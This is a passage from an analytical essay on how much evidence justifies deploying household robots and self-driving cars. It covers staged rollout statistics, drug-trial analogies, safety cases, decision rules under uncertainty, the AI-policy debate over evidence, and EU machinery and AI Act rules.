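For a tenfold expansion, almost all of an assessor's confidence has to come from the prior. If use expands in small steps, an assessor who starts out only 50% confident can still be 95% confident about the next step. But small steps are slow. Growing from 100 hours of total use to a million takes 51 steps if each adds a fifth of the past total, and only seven if each adds three times the past total.

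In Bishop and colleagues' example, a developer is 80% confident in its self-driving car and accepts a 10% chance of an accident in each step. It runs one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. If there are no accidents, the fleet has then completed 13 vehicle-months, which supports another 39. Nine cars would take just over four months to complete those.

Starting with a small fleet limits how many people a fault can hurt, though it doesn't make a faulty car any safer. If a fault causes one accident every 20 vehicle-months, a fleet of 1,000 cars would have about 50 accidents in its first month. The small fleet would, on average, have its first accident in the fourth month, with nine cars on the road.

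A growing fleet uses up its permitted operation faster. Suppose clean use supports five times as much future use. One clean year then covers the next five for a fleet of constant size. If a factory adds cars at a steady rate, total use grows with the square of time, so the first clean year covers only about 1.45 more years (√6 − 1). Five clean years would cover another 7.2 years, or 4.5 if the company then quadrupled production.

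A crane that moves along one track in a factory might plausibly have no dangerous faults, but a household robot that runs on a learned model will have some. Bishop and colleagues say that the method still works approximately if the assessor is confident that the accident rate is very low and the next period is short. In their car example, that rate is one accident in 100 million kilometres, so the chance of an accident in the first million kilometres is 1%, well below the 10% that the developer accepts.

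A single accident removes all confidence under this method. That is reasonable in the first weeks, but not once a fleet is so large that even a safe design would have a few accidents. Bishop and colleagues leave the period in between to later work.

### Lessons from drug trials

Drug developers also expand exposure in steps. A phase 1 trial typically gives a drug to between 20 and 100 people to find a safe dose. Phase 2 looks for benefits and common side effects in up to a few hundred patients, and phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand. Phase 4 follows approval, because rare reactions may not have appeared by then. By the rule of three, a reaction that none of 3,000 patients had could still affect one in 1,000.

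Comparison groups would be useful for robots too. A company could give robots to a random half of 2,000 volunteer homes and record every injury in all 2,000. This would catch harms that nobody thought to blame on the robot, such as falls among people who had become weaker because it did all the lifting. Large drug trials also often have an independent board that sees the results early and can recommend stopping.

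The steps within a stage matter, as a 2006 drug trial in London shows. Doctors gave a new antibody, TGN1412, to six healthy volunteers in just over an hour, and all six suffered organ failure. If the doctors had waited to see how the first volunteer reacted, they could have spared the other five. A robot maker can make the same mistake by sending an update to every home in a trial on the same night.

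### Tying claims to evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. It can combine the results of all these stages. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety case templates for autonomous machines that use machine learning, point out that a claim such as "the system is adequately safe" is too vague to test, so the developer has to split it into smaller claims until evidence bears directly on each one.

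For a household robot, one smaller claim might be that it never lifts a container hotter than 50°C. The evidence could be 3,000 trials with hot and cold pans, and the argument would explain why those trials represent real kitchens. Bloomfield and colleagues also have developers write down "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be wrong. A report that the robot had lifted a boiling kettle would contradict the claim. If every test pan was clean, the claim could still be true, but the support for it would be weaker because grease might affect the heat sensor's readings. The developer would then have to test greasy pans or narrow the claim.

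UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products aimed mainly at driverless vehicles, calls for a safety case that developers keep updating as experience comes in. The safety case links its claims to safety performance indicators, measures that the developer monitors after release against a set threshold. The robot maker could count how often its robots touch a container above 50°C. If that happened more than once in 10,000 hours, the claim about hot containers would no longer be credible, and the company could switch off cooking tasks before anyone got burnt. The standard sets no maximum injury rate, so the company still has to justify its target.

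Even a good safety case may contain a mistake, and when the stated risk is very small, the chance of a mistake can outweigh it, as in Ord and colleagues' example. In workshop slides, Strigini (2025) considers a claimed accident risk of one in 10 million per mission. If there is a 10% chance that the argument is wrong and the true risk is one in 100, the overall risk rises to about one in 1,000. Safe operation without surprises gradually reduces this doubt. Strigini also suggests stating a backup claim, such as one in 10,000, that rests on other facts and would still hold if the main argument failed. With that backup, the overall risk falls to about one in 100,000.

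### From a test flat to 100,000 homes

The plan below is for an invented household robot. A serious injury is one that needs hospital treatment. The company is aiming for one serious injury per million hours, a fifth of the rate assumed earlier for household machines. Each claim holds with 95% confidence if the robot completes that stage, except in the last row, which describes continuing surveillance.

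| Stage | Exposure | Stop after | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test flat with dummies | 3,000 varied trials | Any contact that would injure a person | Such contact happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 similar trials |
| 20 homes of adult volunteers, with an operator in the room | 3,000 hours | Any injury | Fewer than 1 injury per 1,000 supervised hours |
| 100 adult-only homes, with remote supervision | 100,000 hours | 1 serious injury | Fewer than 30 serious injuries per million hours |
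| 1,000 homes, some with children | 950,000 hours | 2 serious injuries | Fewer than 5 per million hours |
| 10,000 homes chosen to resemble those of later buyers | 10 million hours | 13 serious injuries or 1 death | Fewer than 2 per million hours |
| Wide sale to 100,000 homes | 100 million hours a year | 16 serious injuries in a month | No clear sign that the rate has reached 2 per million hours |

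Suppose the robot is much worse than the company thinks and causes 25 serious injuries per million hours. If the company went straight to 10,000 homes, it could expect 250 serious injuries in the first year. Under the plan, the robot has a 92% chance of failing in the 100 adult-only homes. On average, it would seriously injure about one person before the company stopped, provided someone reported each injury at once.

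The stopping rules become less strict as exposure grows because even a robot that meets the target will eventually hurt someone. At the target rate, there is a 61% chance of at least one serious injury during the 1,000-home stage. The company could support the same claim with 600,000 hours and no serious injuries, but a robot that met the target would fail that test 45% of the time. Allowing one serious injury cuts that to about 25% but requires 350,000 more hours of exposure.

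When an operator grabs the robot's arm, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise, so counting injuries is not enough to judge risk during the supervised stage. Salako and Muhammad describe the same problem for monitors that override a self-driving car. Researchers can replay the moments before each intervention in a simulator to estimate whether there was real danger, but the estimate then depends on the simulator.

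The plan can't show that deaths will be rare. Ten million hours without a death would still be consistent with a rate of 3 deaths per 10 million hours, which would mean 30 deaths a year once the robot is widely sold. Confidence that deaths will be rare has to come from other parts of the safety case, such as limits on the robot's force and a ban on handling hot liquids or medicines.

### Updates and unusual early users

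The plan takes more than three years, and a company that updates its robots monthly would go through about 40 versions in that time. As with self-driving cars, hours from earlier versions count only as far as the company can justify believing that each update did no harm. Bloomfield and colleagues' template for updates separates the claim that a change is a good idea from the claim that engineers have implemented and installed it correctly, and both claims need evidence. After Waymo's cars entered construction zones in May 2026, fixing the problem was clearly a good idea, but cars entered another closure in November.

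A company can freeze the software during each stage, but then known faults may stay in people's homes for a year. It can instead send each update to a few robots first. If 100 robots use a new version for 20 hours each, there is a 98% chance of catching a fault that hurts someone once in 500 hours, but only a 2% chance of catching one that hurts someone once in 100,000 hours. Because small releases are likely to catch only faults that cause frequent injuries, a major change, such as a new robot foundation model, should send the robot back at least to the supervised homes.

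Early users may also differ from later ones. Bishop and colleagues note that a single test car can't sample every region where a future fleet will drive. Similarly, the first people to buy a household robot may be unusually careful, wealthy or childless. Suppose the robot causes one serious injury per million hours when no child is at home and nine when a child is. If children are present for 5% of the early hours and 25% of later ones, the overall rate rises from 1.4 to 3.0 injuries per million hours, even though the robot hasn't changed.

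The company can reduce this problem by choosing trial homes that match later ones and reporting results separately for each group. Children might be present for only 5% of the 950,000 hours in the 1,000-home stage, or 47,500 hours. Even with no injuries in that time, the upper bound from the rule of three would be about 63 serious injuries per million hours with children present.

### Pressure to pass, and people who never agreed

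In *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, Koetsier (2026) expected humanoids to begin working without fences within 18 months and wrote that safety standards were nowhere near ready. Makers already had large pre-orders. A company in that position loses money every month it spends on a trial, and a competitor may skip the trial.

A company may be tempted to repeat a failed stage until the robot passes. A robot that causes 25 serious injuries per million hours has an 8% chance of passing the 100-home stage by luck. If the company could blame each failure on something minor and start again, the robot would have a 34% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. Managers might also class a hospital visit as unrelated to the robot. The company can guard against both problems by publishing the stopping rules in advance, reporting every attempt and letting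 outsiders decide what counts as an injury. It will be more willing if a regulator or insurer requires the same of its competitors.

Adults who host a trial robot can weigh the risks and refuse, but a visiting child, a care worker, or a pedestrian whose street becomes part of a robotaxi trial usually can't. In the early stages, a company testing a home robot could have it stop whenever someone from outside the household comes within reach. This would protect visitors at first, but it would produce almost no evidence about how safe the robot is around them, so some visitors would still have to be the first exposed later.

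A notice at the door would give visitors some choice, and an ethics committee could review the plan on their behalf, as one does for drug trials. The company could also promise to pay for injuries without requiring proof of fault. None of this is consent, so the company should count injuries to outsiders separately and set a stricter stopping rule for them than for the people who chose to have the robot.

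## What should be decided while the evidence is thin?

Whether to sell a robot or update its software depends on how much a failure would cost as well as how likely it is. Suppose a company thinks a software update has a 5% chance of containing a serious fault, and that the update is worth about $100,000 if it works. If the update is for robot vacuum cleaners and the fault would cost $200,000, the expected loss is $10,000 and the company should install it. If the update is for robots that lift patients and the fault would cost $20 million, the expected loss is $1 million and the company should wait.

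The company can be more careful with patients without changing its estimate. An engineer who raises it from 5% to 30% to stop the update may succeed, but will also mislead colleagues who use the figure to decide which faults to look for first.

It also matters whether a mistake can be undone. A company can launch a year later, but it can't undo an injury such as a broken hip. This seems to favour waiting, although people may also get hurt during the delay.

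### The cost of waiting for better cars

Nidhi Kalra, who co-wrote *Driving to Safety*, later worked with David Groves to estimate how waiting for safer self-driving cars would affect American road deaths. In *The Enemy of Good* (2017), they compared allowing the cars once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. They modelled 500 scenarios, which varied factors such as how quickly people buy the cars, how quickly the cars improve and whether ordinary cars also get safer.

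RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the scenarios:

| | Allow slightly safer cars | Wait for nearly perfect cars |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction, compared with human drivers | 10% better | About 90% better |
| Years until they do 80% of driving | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

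In the first scenario the cars are also about 90% safer by 2035, because they learn from the miles they drive. The permissive policy saved more lives in every scenario over 30 years and in nearly all of them over 15 years, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*.

These results depend on regulators knowing that the cars are 10% safer, and Kalra acknowledged that there was no accepted way to establish this before wide use. More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. If self-driving cars did 1% of the driving, about 370 people would have died over the same miles with human drivers. Cars that were 10% safer would prevent 37 deaths a year, while cars that were 50% more dangerous would cause 185 extra. If these were the only two possibilities, a regulator counting only that year's deaths would have to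 be more than 83% confident that the cars were the safer kind before allowing them. Counting long-run gains would lower that threshold, provided that someone noticed if the cars were dangerous and took them off the road.

The assumption that driverless cars must be widely used to improve also looks weaker now. After 7.1 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 85% below the human rate. A rule requiring 75% fewer injury crashes would have delayed Waymo very little, but one requiring proof of 75% fewer deaths would still be keeping it off the road. How long a strict policy delays deployment therefore depends heavily on which harm it covers and how much proof it requires.

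Kalra thought the right threshold was probably somewhere between slightly safer and nearly perfect. She didn't recommend the most permissive policy, and warned that a backlash after one crash could halt the whole industry. RAND disclosed that her husband was a co-founder of a self-driving company and said he had no influence on the work.

The argument for deploying early is harder to apply to household robots. Self-driving cars replace human driving, which kills tens of thousands of Americans a year. But a chore like folding laundry rarely causes deaths, so a year's delay would mostly be an inconvenience. The argument is stronger for robots that lift patients, because that work injures nurses.

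### Who should have to prove what?

Defenders of precaution think developers should have to show that a robot is safe enough, rather than regulators having to show that it is dangerous. The developer chose to create the risk, earns money from it and holds the logs, so it can produce evidence more easily than anyone else. Visitors and neighbours usually don't share the profits or get a chance to refuse the risk. Perlo and colleagues agree and want national authorities to require robots to pass safety evaluations before public use.

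When there is little evidence, the burden of proof alone can decide whether robots stay in use. Suppose 100 robots have worked a total of 365,000 hours and seriously injured three people, and society would accept up to five serious injuries per million hours. The observed rate is about eight per million hours, but the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2 to 24, so the developer can't show that the robots meet the limit and the regulator can't show that they exceed it. The robots therefore have to stop if the developer has the burden of proof, but can carry on if the regulator has it.

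A strict burden of proof may also be impossible to meet. Even with no injuries, a developer would need 600,000 hours of use to show that the rate is below five, and it can't collect those hours unless it is allowed to start. People focused on precaution can also overlook the harm that continues without the robots, such as injuries to nurses.

Defenders can answer the first objection by asking for less proof when fewer people are exposed, as in staged deployment. The second objection is a reason to compare the robot with what people do now, but not a reason to make the regulator prove danger, because the developer is also best placed to measure the benefits.

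### Three decision rules

Suppose a regulator must decide whether to allow a company to put 10,000 robots in homes, where each would run for 1,000 hours a year. The regulator knows only that the robots cause between one and 25 serious injuries per million hours. Suppose also that they would prevent 60 serious injuries a year, such as those from falling off stepladders. By the end of the first year, the regulator will know the true rate and will withdraw the robots if they are dangerous.

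The table shows the net number of serious injuries prevented over two years at each end of the range. Regret is the difference between an option's result and the best result available at the same injury rate.

| Option | 1 injury per million hours | 25 injuries per million hours | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sell all 10,000 now | 100 | −190 | −190 | 190 |
| Sell 1,000, then expand if safe | 55 | −19 | −19 | 45 |
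| Ban for two years | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A regulator who wants to make the worst possible outcome as mild as possible will ban the robot. One who wants to minimize the largest possible regret will start with 1,000 homes. To use expected value, the regulator also needs a probability that the robot is dangerous. If that probability is 10%, selling all 10,000 robots now prevents 71 injuries on average, compared with 48 for the smaller start. If it is 40%, selling them all causes an average of 16 more injuries than it prevents, while the smaller start still prevents 25.

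Expected value favors the full launch if the probability is below about 21%, the smaller start between 21% and 74%, and the ban above that. A regulator who knows only that the probability is between 10% and 40% therefore can't use expected value alone to choose between the full launch and the smaller start. Disagreement among experts matters to this decision only when their estimates fall on different sides of a threshold. For example, experts who estimate 15% and 25% would choose different options, but experts who estimate 30% and 60% would both choose the smaller start.

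Neither of the other two rules requires a probability, but both have problems. The worst-case rule would ban the robot even if the chance of danger were one in a million. That rule is easier to defend when the worst outcome would leave nobody able to correct the mistake, as a successful coup might.

Adding an option that nobody chooses can change which option is best under the least-regret rule. Suppose the maker also proposes selling 30,000 robots at once, which would prevent 300 injuries or cause 570. Because more injuries could now be prevented, the largest regret of the smaller start rises from 45 to 245. The largest regret of the 10,000-robot launch rises only to 200, so that launch becomes the least-regret choice. A maker could therefore get its preferred plan approved by also submitting a reckless one.

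### The dispute over evidence in AI policy

Governments face the same choice with AI in general, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly while evidence about its risks emerges slowly. Early rules may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious harm. The report doesn't recommend a policy.

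Some researchers and politicians want strong evidence before governments act. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado argued that new rules should wait until we understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. The computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors took the narrower position that "highly committal" policies should require a high standard of evidence, which leaves room for lighter policies.

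This view is reasonable because a rule written for an imagined danger may miss the real one, and companies and regulators may then be stuck with the rule. For example, if a government had required every home robot to cut its motors in an emergency, two-legged robots might have become more dangerous, because they fall over without power.

In response, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding too much evidence favours inaction, because the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, researchers study what is easy to measure, and there is no data on harms that have not happened before. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth. By the exact formula used earlier, nine successes are consistent with a failure rate as high as 28%.

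They also compare today's calls for more research with those of the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, which used scientific uncertainty to delay regulation. They object that Bommasani's article didn't list the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. Readers should know about such ties, but the ties don't make the article's argument wrong, just as Kalra's marriage doesn't invalidate her model.

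In their reply, Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do, from process regulation, which governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to keep records. A ban on home robots carrying hot liquids would be substantive, while a duty to report burns would be process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited knowledge can be a reason to delay substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these produce the missing knowledge.

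Two objections to reporting duties are that the paperwork is a burden and that the duties will lead to bans. Casper and colleagues answer that big AI developers have already promised to do much of this work, and that any later ban would come from people acting on what the reports showed. Their answer about bans is convincing. Their answer about the burden is weaker for a robot start-up with 30 employees, which may have made no such promises and could find an independent risk assessment expensive.

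The two camps disagree less than their rhetoric suggests. Bommasani's group also called for incident reporting and monitoring, though Casper and colleagues complain that it didn't say what regulators should do. Supporters of evidence-based policy have since asked governments to reward testing before release, require more public disclosure and protect outside researchers from legal action. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends that policymakers set up reporting systems that generate evidence. The remaining disagreement is mostly about substantive rules for harms that haven't happened yet.

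### What the rules require of general-purpose robots

The European Union has some of the most detailed rules, but they are still changing. Its Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027 and replaces a 2006 directive, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). Before selling a machine, the maker must meet health and safety requirements that cover emergency stops, software, and hazards such as people getting trapped. Independent testing organisations check some machines.

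The Machinery Regulation also prohibits machines with "self-evolving behaviour" from acting beyond their "defined task and movement space". This limit makes sense for a factory arm but is hard to apply to a robot that takes spoken instructions. If the maker defines the task as "housework", the limit excludes very little. If the maker lists 40 approved chores instead, the robot would be much easier to test but no longer general-purpose.

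After sale, makers must keep data on the machine's safety-related decisions for a year. Perlo and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months, and that neither law is clear about who should monitor robots in use. They also doubt that laboratories accustomed to testing materials and locks could evaluate AI-powered robots.

The European Union dealt with some of the overlap in July 2026 by amending the AI Act. The Act's main requirements for "high-risk" AI will now apply to certain listed uses, such as some kinds of biometric identification, from 2 December 2027, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. Machinery makers will follow the Machinery Regulation instead of most of the AI Act. The European Commission must add matching AI requirements to that regulation, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. According to Northern Ireland's Department for the Economy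 (2026), these requirements include risk management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents.

Makers could therefore sell household humanoids in Europe for more than a year and a half before the AI-specific duties to monitor them and report serious incidents apply. General consumer safety law may cover some accidents in the meantime. EUROGIP notes that the amendment was meant to reorganise the duties, not to remove them, but that its effect will depend on what the Commission writes. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) also criticises the amendment, but argues that the AI Act demands too much and that the EU has only gained time.

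Part of the delay comes from missing technical standards. A maker that follows a recognised standard can presume that it complies with the requirements the standard covers. The standards organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By then they had published only one standard, on quality management. Robot makers may use AI Act standards until the Machinery Regulation has its own, but for now they have little to use.

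International standards exist for industrial robots (ISO 10218) and for service robots, including those in homes (ISO 13482). But there appears to be no finished standard specifically for humanoids, which have to keep their balance as well as avoid hurting people. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that safety standards lagged behind the technology.

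A proposed US federal programme, AV STEP, would have makers of automated vehicles share details of their simulations, operating domains and oversight. Perlo and colleagues think it could be a model for programmes covering other robots, but say it is unclear which agency would run them.

### Which duties would produce the missing evidence?

Casper and colleagues list 15 process rules, mostly with large AI models in mind. Rules such as registration, incident reports, monitoring after release and whistleblower protection fit robots well, but others, such as reporting how much computing power a developer uses, would reveal little about robot injuries. Of the seven jurisdictions they compared, only the EU fully required monitoring reports in February 2025. For machinery, that requirement may not apply until August 2028.

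The most valuable new rule for robots would require makers to publish hours of use. In the earlier hospital delivery robot example, uncertainty about hours affected the estimated injury rate more than unreported injuries did. Makers of connected robots probably know the hours already, so reporting them would cost little.

Makers should also report the software version, the severity of each injury and the kind of place where it happened. Without the version, nobody outside the company can tell whether an update made the robot more dangerous. Near misses are too numerous to report individually, but a regulator could ask for a random sample with the sensor recordings. Recordings from homes raise privacy problems, so independent inspectors might have to view them on the company's premises.

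Reports also need a common format before anyone can combine them. The European Union moved in the wrong direction with its 2026 amendment to the AI Act, which removed the Commission's power to impose a single template for monitoring plans. The Commission will instead publish a voluntary template by September 2027. That gives companies flexibility, but it also lets one maker count the hours a robot is switched on while another counts only the hours it moves. If a robot moves for a quarter of the time it is switched on, the second method makes its injury rate look four times as high.

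These duties should apply to every maker, because under voluntary reporting a company that reports 30 injuries looks worse than a competitor that reports none, even if the competitor didn't check for any. Casper and colleagues also quote legal advice warning companies that engineers' written concerns can help the other side in court. A company that follows such advice may end up with less evidence about its own robots.

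Companies and regulators also have to decide in advance how to respond to the reports. One way is an "if-then" commitment, in which a company or regulator agrees to take a particular action if a measure crosses a threshold. For example, a maker could agree to stop sales if independent inspectors found more than five serious injuries per million hours. An optimist who expects one such injury per million hours and a pessimist who expects 25 could both sign this, because each thinks the evidence will prove them right. Counting injuries wouldn't work for a harm whose first case is a catastrophe, so the threshold there would have to be an earlier sign, such as a test in which outsiders took control of several robots at once.
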